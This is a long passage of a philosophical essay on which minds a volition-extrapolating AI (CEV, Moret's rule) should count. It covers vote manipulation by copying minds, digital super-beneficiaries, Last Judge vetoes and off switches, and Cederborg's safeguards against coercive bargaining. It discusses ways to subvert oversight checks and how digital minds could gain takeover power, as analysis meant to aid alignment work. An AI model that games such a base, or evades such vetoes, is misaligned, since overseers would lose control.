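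Choosing which minds to create gives members more power than deciding whether to admit chimpanzees, because chimpanzees already have wants of their own, while members can specify what new minds will want. A majority could even use this power to get around a supermajority rule. Suppose the AI acts only on a two-thirds vote but creates minds whenever a simple majority asks. Six members out of ten can't get their way, but if they create two loyal newcomers, they have eight votes out of twelve, which is exactly two-thirds. The minority is safe only if creating minds also requires a two-thirds vote.

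Members also have to consider whom the newcomers would create in turn. Yudkowsky noticed a related difficulty in 2004. CEV looks ahead to check whether the past threatens things that people will later value, but its own output is one of the main influences on that future. He was still considering what order to evaluate these things in to avoid an infinite recursion. Moret's rule partly solves this problem by making the list of voters definite at each moment, but members' votes still depend on predictions about later lists, which are themselves affected by those votes.

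It isn't obviously wrong for existing minds to choose their successors, since somebody has to and parents do something similar. But parents can't specify how their children will vote. A majority that can specify how new minds will vote may stay in power indefinitely, even if every new mind has full standing from the start.

### Whether counting the victims would be enough

New minds get a say only after they exist, so they can be harmed before they are counted. Moret accepts that the AI might begin something that causes vast suffering, but he expects the victims' votes to stop it. He concludes that astronomical suffering caused by the AI's actions would "almost become impossible".

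His argument is strong when the suffering would otherwise last a long time. If a trillion minds would have suffered for a million years and the AI stops the suffering after a day, it has prevented nearly all of the harm. Foresight should also prevent some harm, because people have little reason to build something they expect the AI to shut down soon.

Still, a trillion minds that each suffer for one second suffer for about 31,700 years in total. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, the trillion minds would experience almost 32 million years of suffering in that second. The timing of the updates therefore matters. If the AI updated its base once a day, a mind running at that speed could suffer for 2.7 subjective years before the AI counted it.

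Some minds might never be counted, because the AI could create them after one update and delete them before the next. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete obsolete digital minds and replace them with newer ones.

Constant updating wouldn't completely solve this. In Yudkowsky's example of a selfish 80%, just over 360 million victims could defeat the majority if each cared ten times as much as an owner did. Suppose the owners keep only 300 million victims at a time, and delete and replace them every day. The victims would lose every vote, although there would be about 110 billion of them a year. Moret would also give animals standing, and their votes might change the numbers. But his argument relies on many victims existing at once, and astronomical suffering doesn't require that.

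The AI must also still be able to help new minds when they appear. If it lets a spacecraft carry microbes to a distant planet, animals might evolve there long after it has lost the ability to help them. And if Moret's procedure can rewrite itself, as CEV can, the present members could repeal the rule that gives newcomers standing before creating the minds it would have protected. Designers could prevent this by making the rule permanent, but then nobody could correct it if it turned out to be a mistake.

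Moret's claim is most convincing for large, lasting populations that the AI recognises as sentient and can still reach. If his rule worked as he intends, it would probably make vast suffering less likely than a base of living humans would, but "almost impossible" seems too strong.

### Copying oneself before the count

People can also manipulate the base before the procedure starts. In a story that a forum user posted in 2010, Dr. Evil learns that a rival team will start CEV in a week. He can't build a superintelligence in time, but he can scan his own brain and run the scan on a computer. CEV gives every human equal weight, so he makes a trillion copies of himself. He gives each copy one unique experience, in the hope that CEV will count them as separate people. The copies are otherwise identical, so he can compress them into the space of a few hundred uncompressed copies. Everyone else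 combined ends up with less than 1% of the weight.

A few copies can change the result of a small vote. If ten people favour X over Y by 6 to 4 and one of the four makes three copies of herself, Y wins by 7 to 6. One reader of the story noticed that killing opponents would also work. If three of the six were dead, Y would win by 4 to 3. Copying yourself might be legal, though, whereas killing people is a crime.

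The trick may not help Dr. Evil, who wants to rule the world. As another reader pointed out, each of his copies would want to be the ruler, so they would mostly vote against each other. The trick works much better for someone who wants a particular kind of future and doesn't mind who is in charge.

A more radical reply is that nothing has gone wrong, because if a trillion copies of Dr. Evil exist and can be disappointed, what they want matters. That is hard to dismiss as a point about their welfare, but it doesn't follow that his plan for the universe deserves more weight than it did the week before, when only one person had thought of it.

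The problem can also arise without cheating. Suppose a scientist copies himself into a trillion branches, each testing one hypothesis, and plans to merge them when he finds the answer. If CEV starts while the branches are running, the AI has to decide whether he has one vote or a trillion.

Schwitzgebel (2023) gives a similar example, the "fission-fusion monster", in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*. The monster is one individual on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday, and one again on Wednesday, with the memories of all thousand. On Thursday it splits again, and two hundred of the copies go off to lead separate lives. In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that "one person, one vote" assumes people are easy to count, and that there may be no clear answer to how many people a system is if it can split and merge at will. They also think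 an AI could be a person without feelings, provided it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. If they are right, even a perfect test for sentience would miss some of the people entitled to vote.

### How fast and how strong

Copying matters partly because it could be fast. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital populations to grow as fast as people can build the hardware, so changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a small fraction of one lifetime. If one digital mind and its copies doubled in number every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans in 33 months. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to political control, including control over taxes and property.

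A single mind might also have an unusually strong claim. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. They call a being a "super-patient" if its interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans, though many philosophers deny that such a being is possible.

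Super-beneficiaries are a problem for a procedure that considers strength of preference, as Yudkowsky's does. In the vote of 6 to 4 against Y, a single new mind would reverse the result, without being copied, if its preference for Y were more than twice as strong as a human's.

Designers could ignore how strongly each mind wants things. Shulman and Bostrom explain that a mind's choices show which of its own desires are stronger, but not whether its desires are stronger than another mind's, so comparing minds requires an extra rule. Some proposed rules give every mind an equal say overall, which removes most of the advantage of having intense desires. But under such a rule, a digital thermostat could have as much say as a person. Copying would also become more rewarding, because every copy would get a full share. People would then have a reason to build many cheap minds, rather than the minds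 with intense desires that they have a reason to build when strength counts.

A minimum standard would at least exclude thermostats. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked its experts to consider only minds whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human, so that their forecasts would be comparable. If the same standard were used to decide which minds belong in the extrapolation base, it might exclude most animals, but copies of humans would easily meet it.

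### Who loses under each remedy

Suppose again that six of ten people favour X and four favour Y, and that one of the four has made three copies of herself. A company has also started three unrelated digital minds for ordinary reasons, and they happen to favour Y. The table shows what several remedies would do, assuming that the ten vote on admission according to whether they want X or Y.

| Remedy | Extra votes for the copies | Votes for the unrelated minds | Result |
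|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | Y, 10 to 6 |
| A cutoff date before any of the six existed | 0 | 0 | X, 6 to 4 |
| One vote shared by the original and her copies | 0 | 3 | Y, 7 to 6 |
| All newcomers capped at one vote in total | 0.5 | 0.5 | X, 6 to 5 |
| Consent of a majority of the original ten | 0 | 0 | X, 6 to 4 |
| Votes for biological humans only | 0 | 0 | X, 6 to 4 |

Having copies share a vote is the only remedy here that treats them differently from unrelated minds. The others stop anyone from gaining votes by making copies, but they also exclude, or nearly exclude, minds that nobody created for their votes.

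A cutoff date is the simplest rule to apply. If the designers announce it in advance, people can make their copies before it. If they choose a date in the past, they exclude everyone born since. On Baum's figures, a cutoff fifteen years before the AI starts would remove about a quarter of humanity, all of them children. The writer who told the Dr. Evil story also asked why the population of 2000 should be the right one, when some groups had grown much faster than others since 1900. Whatever date they choose, the designers treat growth as legitimate before it and suspect afterwards. A cutoff would also exclude future minds permanently unless the base later voted to include them.

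Shulman and Bostrom mention a rule that would make people share their voting power with any copies they create. They suggest testing a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. The vote-sharing rule does fairly well on this test, because if people could duplicate themselves at will, most of us would probably want to prevent elections from going to whoever could afford the most duplicates.

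But the rule disadvantages copies who become different people. Each of Schwitzgebel's two hundred independent copies would have a thousandth of a vote, no matter how long they had lived apart. He points out that they could regain influence only by merging with the others, which might be much like dying. A designer would need to specify when a copy has become a new person, and Dr. Evil would claim that one unique experience is enough. The rule also does not address minds that someone builds from scratch to want Y.

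Worse, sharing votes can remove the protection Moret hoped to give victims. Someone who wanted to torture a trillion minds could make them all copies of one mind, and they would then share a single vote. Moret's protection for victims and Dr. Evil's trick with copies both depend on large numbers of minds carrying great weight, so a rule based only on how minds came into existence can't allow one and prevent the other.

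Some readers of the story proposed giving less weight to minds that closely resemble others, whatever their origin. A trillion Dr. Evils would then count for little more than one. But people who agree with each other also resemble each other to some extent, so the same rule could give a political party with millions of members barely more weight than a few people with unusual views. Under this rule, the variety of views would matter more than the number of people who hold them.

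A cap on new votes slows the growth of newcomers' influence. If the total number of votes could grow by only 1% a year, newcomers would need about 70 years to have as many votes as the original members. A permanent ceiling on their share, such as one third of all votes, would keep them in the minority. Adopting either limit assumes that the original members' influence is worth protecting. Both limits most restrict whichever group grows fastest, even if its members are suffering and need the votes.

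Designers might instead limit the creation of new minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare digital reproduction to a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Society would surely restrict its use, perhaps by setting a quota or by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. Bonds favour the rich, and both measures restrict the freedom to reproduce, which most people consider important.

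Discounting votes for uncertainty about personhood wouldn't stop a copier either. Schwitzgebel considers giving an AI system 15% of a vote if there is a 15% chance that it is a person. The copier would then need fourteen copies instead of three to overturn the vote of 6 to 4. If the copies really are persons, the discount also makes them second-class citizens, which is one reason he finds the compromise unsatisfactory.

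A rule that only biological humans can vote would stop anyone from gaining votes by copying minds, at least until bodies can be copied too. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) proposes a similar rule for online voting, in which only natural persons take part, each has one vote, and nobody can buy more voting power. This is a sensible way to prevent fake accounts (Sybil attacks). In a volition procedure, however, it would also exclude a person who had moved permanently from her body to a computer and never made a copy. That would violate Shulman and Bostrom's principle that what a mind is made of shouldn't affect its moral status, unless there is a reason to base standing on something other than moral status.

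### Minds that someone builds to agree

The remaining remedy, consent, lets existing members decide which newcomers get standing. It disadvantages anyone who would disagree with the majority, and it assumes that being here first gives members the right to decide. Dr. Evil could evade it by persuading the members, or by making his copies early enough that they are one of the groups whose consent the rule requires.

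Members could also get the newcomers' consent by designing them to give it. Shulman and Bostrom take this option seriously because they think a compromise could leave almost everyone very well off. If digital super-beneficiaries had 99.99% of all resources and humans had 0.01%, the result would be about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants to maximise total welfare. Advanced technology might create so much wealth that humans would find their 0.01% more than 90% as good as having everything. To keep the larger side from later taking the rest, they suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement.

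They are unsure whether it is acceptable to design minds in this way. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them loyal. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has no natural default and must give a new mind some preferences, and that a designed mind might hold its preferences without the inner conflict we would fear in an engineered child. Both replies have some force. But if the designers wrote the newcomers' support into them, that support is not evidence that the arrangement is fair, much as a base's confirmation of itself is only weak evidence that it is the right one.

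*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favours some rights for digital people, such as owning property and making contracts, because these could prevent great injustice. But it also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. It suggests setting minimum standards for the kinds of minds that people may create. Such standards could rule out minds built to suffer or to want only one thing. Somebody would still have to write the standards, and the minds they ruled out would have no say in them because they would never exist.

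### When predicting a mind creates one

A volition procedure might also create minds just by working out what people want. In his 2004 FAQ, Yudkowsky included the question of what happens if the AI can't model people without simulating them in so much detail that the simulations become people.

In his ideal, the AI would approximate what someone would think after various improvements, such as fifty more years of growing up. Suppose it ran a detailed model of each of eight billion people through a hundred possible versions of those fifty years. It would run 800 billion models, with 40 trillion years of experience between them. If the models were people, those whose volitions the AI had set out to extrapolate would make up only about 1% of all people.

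It would then be unclear who counted as "everyone alive". If the models had standing, the AI would need to extrapolate them too, perhaps by making further models. If they didn't, the procedure would have created hundreds of billions of people, used them to find out what others wanted and then switched them off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that society might ban attempts to simulate living people without their consent. Such a ban would prevent an AI from running detailed models of infants, or of tribes that have never heard of computers, because neither group could consent.

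Yudkowsky's main answer is that predicting a person needn't involve creating one. We often guess what our friends will do without creating new people in our heads. He accepts that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, but thinks the AI might still be able to predict humanity as a whole. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something in a perfect extrapolation. That would be enough to act on, whereas with a range of 49% to 53% the AI wouldn't know which side had the majority.

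Averaging over billions of people helps only if the errors are largely independent. Yudkowsky worried that the ban might cause systematic bias. If simplified models all missed whatever makes people recoil from cruelty, adding more of them wouldn't correct the mistake. The bias might be worst on moral questions such as which simulations are sentient, because the AI might be unable to model people thinking that question through. He had no solution, and asked readers to raise the problem again in a year.

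Moret's version would need more of these models, because it extrapolates animals and digital minds as well as humans. If detailed models can feel, modelling every creature in pain could produce suffering on the scale Moret wants to prevent. To avoid this, the AI would have to know which models would be sentient before it ran them, so its programmers would need to give it a test for sentience before it extrapolated anyone.

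## Protecting future minds without giving them a vote

Designers who doubt they could write such a test might prefer to extrapolate only the volition of living humans and protect everyone else by limiting what the AI may do with the result.

### One judge and one bit

Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge reviews the AI's extrapolated outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Arbital adds that if the answer is 0, the programmers should learn nothing else. The judge, a volunteer, might even sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. Presumably the fear is that programmers who knew what the judge disliked would adjust the procedure until they got a future they wanted.

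Arbital explains the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a CEV. They may cancel a good future if they look at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. But if they refuse on principle to look, an unforeseen fault may turn their world into paperclips.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which Americans of 1800 see the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolishing slavery had been a good idea. He says something about our own future is certain to horrify us too, however well things go. So a judge can't treat horror as proof that something is wrong. A judge from 1800 who vetoed the year 2000 might have harmed the people who most needed protection.

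*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (Cederborg, 2023) examines a version in which the AI also extrapolates the judge and gives the extrapolated judge the off switch. A team might disable the switch after several refusals, because it thought the judge was faulty or feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. Also, if the programmers misunderstand what a human mind is, the AI might extrapolate something that resembles their judge, Steve, but isn't quite him. This extrapolated judge might understand that the outcome is terrible and still approve it, because it feels that a non-human has no right to overrule humans.

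The programmers could require the extrapolated judge to approve of the extrapolation method. Cederborg points out that this favours judges who can't see what is wrong with it. If the AI has used the same flawed method on everyone else, the requirement removes the judges most likely to notice the flaw.

Cederborg doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. He accepts that a judge might do some good, as a seat belt does, and objects only to the belief that it makes people completely safe. He also considers Bill, an ordinary person with no connection to the judge. A check that catches technical failures helps the team achieve its aim, which is bad for Bill if the aim is bad for him. Future minds are in much the same position, except that they lack Bill's share in the base.

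### How much a veto decides

Yudkowsky's principle is that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers may refuse to launch a CEV but may not edit it.

The distinction between rejecting an outcome and choosing one weakens if a judge can refuse and try again. Suppose only one in a thousand plausible outcomes would please the judge, and each attempt produces a plausible outcome at random. A judge who could refuse forever would eventually get an outcome they liked. With three attempts, the chance is about 0.3%. Yudkowsky's limit of about three tries, or 1.6 bits, therefore does a lot to stop a judge from using a veto to choose the outcome.

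The limit also guards against mistakes. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being good, a 10% chance of having only flaws the judge can't see, and an 80% chance of having a flaw the judge can see. The chance of launching something with hidden flaws is then 24% for a team that allows itself three attempts and 47% for one that allows itself twelve.

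Three attempts may not be enough to protect future minds, because each may extrapolate the same people. If most of those people don't care what happens to digital minds, the second and third attempts will probably fail for the same reason as the first. If the attempts were independent, each had a 20% chance of mistreating future minds, and the judge always noticed, all three would fail less than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky's suggested replacements would avoid the shared problem by extrapolating someone else, such as an idealized human with an initial push toward altruism or an imaginary civilization of very nice people. But the programmers would then be choosing whom to extrapolate based on the result they wanted, though from a very short list.

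Bits are also a poor measure of what is at stake, because they depend on how many alternatives someone can choose among, not on how much those alternatives differ. A judge who decides between a future with a trillion tortured minds and one without them has only one bit of influence.

Another limit of a veto is that it can stop living people from creating miserable minds but can't get them to create happy ones. If the base decides to leave every other galaxy empty, the judge can only accept this or shut the AI down.

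### The contributors' vote

In Arbital's three-stage check, extrapolated versions of the project's contributors replace the judge. The AI works out everyone's CEV, and the contributors' combined volition can approve or reject it but not change its details. If they reject it, the AI works out the fallback CEV, which leaves out people who would disregard others if given unchecked power, and the contributors vote again. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down. The check has three possible outcomes, so the contributors have at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as with three tries.

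The AI deletes people's worries about being checked, and any thought among the contributors that they might prefer the fallback, so that the vote doesn't turn into a negotiation. The contributors have to judge whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something nicer by rejecting it.

Larger contributors have more weight, but a contribution can be measured in several ways. Arbital mentions what people actually did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. Suppose Fred gives the project $1 million, which is 1% of his fortune, and Grace gives $10,000, which is all she has. Fred would accept a world in which people own artificial slaves, and Grace wouldn't. If weight depends on the amount given, Fred has 99% of it and the slaves aren't freed. If it depends on the share of what each could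 have given, Grace has 99% and the AI moves on to the fallback.

Future minds can't contribute to a project that ends before they exist, so the vote protects them only if the contributors care about them. As with animals, the fallback protects them only if the designers count them among the "others" whom people must not disregard.

Arbital defends the final shutdown by saying that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built. That seems right, but the shutdown does little to protect future minds, because whoever builds the next powerful AI will decide what happens to them.

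### Making "no" easier than "yes"

The programmers could instead write caution into the AI's rules. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules do this by requiring less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, and the least agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures.

Suppose the AI prevents an act if at least 15% of the base opposes it. In Yudkowsky's example of a selfish 80%, the other 20% could then stop owners from torturing the minds they create, even though the victims had no standing. That is a great improvement on majority rule, but the same threshold would let a 15% minority that finds digital minds repugnant stop anyone from creating happy ones. In the case of the twenty digital minds, six of the ten humans object in one version and four in the other. Both groups exceed the 15% threshold, so the AI would not create the minds in either version, whether they would be glad or sorry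 to exist.

It isn't always clear which side is saying "no". The 20% want to prevent torture, while the owners want to prevent the AI from interfering with their computers. Both groups are above 15% and can say they only want to stop something. To apply the rule, designers have to choose a starting point. If they start from what would happen without the AI, banning torture is an intervention and needs more agreement. If they start from a world where nobody creates any minds, creating the victims is the intervention.

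Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the initial dynamic partly because such rules are easier to add later than to remove. Suppose new minds need the approval of 86% of the base, and repealing that requirement also needs 86%. A restriction that people adopted as a temporary precaution could then last as long as 15% of the base wanted to keep it.

A ban that nobody could repeal might protect future minds better than a threshold. Yudkowsky guesses that the initial dynamic's successor will have a built-in Bill of Rights "ruling out deadly darknesses," and that humanity may impose it on every later system forever, even if people change their minds. A permanent ban on torture would be very valuable to future minds. But they would also be bound by everything else their predecessors put in the Bill of Rights, including any mistakes.

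### Who loses by waiting

When the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait. If people's volitions are too chaotic for a young AI to work out, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. He also advises humanity to "Take it sloooow" after superintelligence arrives.

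There is a good case for delaying the creation of minds in particular. If the AI doesn't create a certain kind of mind today, it can usually create one next century, but it can't undo creating one. It can switch the mind off, but the mind will already have lived and may object to dying.

Suppose a new population has an 80% chance of good lives, worth 100 in total, and a 20% chance of bad lives, worth −200. Creating it now has an expected value of 80 − 40 = 40. If some years of research would show whether the lives would be good or bad, the AI could create the population only in the good case, for an expected value of 80. Waiting is then better unless the delay destroys more than half the value of the good lives.

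However, waiting could harm people and animals that are already alive. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die if the programmers suspended the AI for ten years. A superintelligence could presumably save some of them. The living would lose much less if the AI ran normally and postponed only the creation of minds. Even so, a terminally ill woman who could survive only by moving to a computer would die if the rule treated her as a new digital mind. Animals that are already suffering would also keep suffering if the AI left their situation unchanged until people agreed about it.

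The minds that the AI would create today may never exist if it waits a century, because it would probably create different ones by then. On the view that only actual people count, this harms nobody. A possibilist would call it a loss for the minds that are never created and a gain for those created instead.

Delay can also leave the decision to somebody worse. Yudkowsky expects a careless project to destroy the Earth at some unknown date, although he writes in the same document that if the programmers say no, humanity "will be no worse off than before." If such a project has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, the risk over a five-year pause is 41%. A team that shuts down its AI to protect future minds may therefore reduce the chance that any will exist.

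### Preferences about one person

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg proposes protecting each individual by restricting which of other people's wishes about that individual the AI may act on. The paper led Yudkowsky to add his note about bargaining from a random dictator.

In Cederborg's scenario, a tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. All delegates in the parliament bargain from the random-dictator baseline. The fanatics' delegates offer to settle for a lesser punishment if most of the heretics' delegates vote for it.

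Suppose one person in a million is a fanatic, and the worst punishment is ten million times as bad for a heretic as the heretic's favourite outcome is good. If that outcome is worth 1, refusing the offer is worth about 1 − 10 = −9. The heretics' delegates should therefore accept any punishment less than nine times as bad as that outcome is good. If the AI can think of a worse threat, they will have to accept more.

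In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible, and tortures them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. None of these minds has a delegate, and the parliament considers them only because the heretics care about them. A mind outside the base usually benefits when people inside it care what happens to it, but here the heretics' concern makes torturing these minds a way to punish the heretics.

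In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers several ways to repair the voting rule. If the delegates stop bargaining as if the AI will pick a vote at random, a united 51% can do anything it likes to the other 49%, even if it barely cares about doing so. If the AI may do only what makes nobody worse off, nothing is permissible, because among billions of people every option, including inaction, makes someone worse off.

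He also considers adding up everyone's preferences after rescaling them to have the same variance. This gives enormous influence to a person he calls Bob, who wants exactly one option and thinks all the others are equally bad. With n options, the rescaled gap between Bob's favourite and the rest is about √n. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is 2. Bob would outvote eight billion such people if there were more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, which isn't many if the options include every possible design for a successor AI.

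Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person in the base unless it counts as concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both tests, so it gives their delegates no bargaining power.

Cederborg argues that an AI can't have this safeguard and also do whatever a group wants. Imagine that Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't. Nobody has any views about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, which the safeguard would prevent.

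This shows that the two aims can conflict, but not that they often would. Real people have views about autonomy, and their extrapolated volitions might well adopt something like the safeguard. Cederborg doesn't want anyone's safety to depend on that, but Yudkowsky wants to leave the decision to humanity, because ruling out coercion in advance would mean "making the choice for libertarianism for humanity."

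The safeguard also depends on what a preference is about. Someone who wants all the water in a valley for his fountains may have no preference about Steve, yet Steve could die of thirst. A fanatic who thought that torture would save Steve's soul might seem concerned for Steve's well-being. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of the rule to handle his own example, and it probably would. It is less obvious that common sense would settle what living people may do to minds that don't exist yet.

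### A safeguard for someone who doesn't exist

Cederborg's rule protects only the individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates. It would stop the fanatics from creating minds in order to hurt heretics, because that wish is partly about the heretics. But if an owner wants to create minds and torture them for fun, his wish is about minds outside the base, so the rule doesn't apply.

Designers could extend the rule to those minds. In the earlier example of ten humans, divided 6 to 4, and twenty digital minds, suppose that all the humans' preferences are about the digital minds.

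| Whom the safeguard covers | The twenty would be glad | The twenty would be sorry |
|---|---|---|
| The ten humans | Don't create, 6 to 4 | Create, 6 to 4 |
| Everyone who will exist, if the AI creates the twenty | Creating was right, 4 to 0 | Creating was wrong, 4 to 0 |
| Everyone who will exist, if it doesn't | Not creating was right, 6 to 4 | Not creating was wrong, 6 to 4 |
| Everyone who could exist | Create, 4 to 0 | Don't create, 4 to 0 |

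The twenty don't vote in any row. They affect the result only because the AI ignores wishes about them that they wouldn't approve of. Even so, protecting everyone who will exist causes the same problem as actualism. Both options are acceptable in one version, and neither is in the other.

Covering everyone who could exist gives a definite but extreme answer. The glad twenty wouldn't approve of a wish that they never exist, so the AI ignores the six humans who object. If nine of the ten objected, the remaining human would still win 1 to 0. The objectors' preferences would count only if they were about something else, such as keeping land or energy that the twenty would use.

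A more modest version would ignore only wishes to create minds that would regret existing, and would leave other decisions to the living. The AI then wouldn't create the twenty minds that would regret existing, and the living would vote 6 to 4 against creating the twenty that would be glad to exist. This is probably the most useful form of the safeguard for future minds. The AI would still have to predict which minds would have regrets, and a cruel owner could get around the safeguard by designing minds that approved of their own mistreatment.

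### Speaking for the absent

Democracies face a similar problem with future citizens, and some have tried to give them representatives. The methods include parliamentary commissions, independent offices for future generations, quotas for young people and climate lawsuits. In the *Conclusion* to a book on the subject, Lawrence and Reder (2025) argue that proxy representation can give future generations a practical place in making climate law and policy.

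A volition procedure could reserve places in the base for proxies for future people. Suppose the ten living humans favour X over Y by 7 to 3, and the designers add five proxies who all favour Y. Y wins by 8 to 7. With four proxies there would be a tie, and with three, X would win. Nothing about future people determines how many proxies they should have, since there could be a trillion future people or none.

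The number of seats would also affect whether the seats lasted. If the seven who favour X tried to abolish five seats at the next renormalization, the proxies and the other three humans could defeat them by 8 to 7. With only three seats, the seven could abolish them by 7 to 6.

Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, propose choosing representatives whom future generations would accept. These representatives should have knowledge and experience similar to those of future generations, and be motivated to act on their behalf. Byskov and Hyams conclude that communities already suffering from climate change best meet these conditions.

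Using a proxy is sensible for climate planning. Whoever is born in a flooded region will need somewhere dry to live, so a proxy can say something useful without knowing who those people will be. Digital minds are harder to speak for, because no living person has ever been copied or thought a thousand times faster than a human. If we don't know what these minds will be like, we can't tell who resembles them or whom they would accept as a proxy.

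A superintelligence might be able to predict whom a particular group of future minds would accept as a proxy. But different groups might accept different proxies, and the AI may be deciding which group will exist. Someone would still have to specify which minds to consider, as with any count of possible minds. If the AI could predict those minds that well, it could also extrapolate their volitions directly and would hardly need a proxy.

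Using proxies in CEV raises another difficulty. A lawyer who represents a child argues for what is good for the child, whatever the lawyer personally wants, but CEV would extrapolate what the proxy herself wants. She might turn out to care more about her own family than about minds a million years away. Designers could choose proxies who care deeply about the future, but such people disagree about it. One may want as many happy lives as possible, while another wants no new lives until nobody is suffering.

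Designers could instead give proxies written instructions. A proxy instructed to represent everyone who will exist could ask for good living conditions, but she wouldn't know whether to argue for creating more minds. If she represented everyone who could exist, she would have clients who couldn't all be created. A much simpler instruction would be to object only to creating lives so bad that the people living them would wish they had never begun. She could follow it knowing little else about what future minds would want, but she would have nothing to say about which of the remaining minds should exist.
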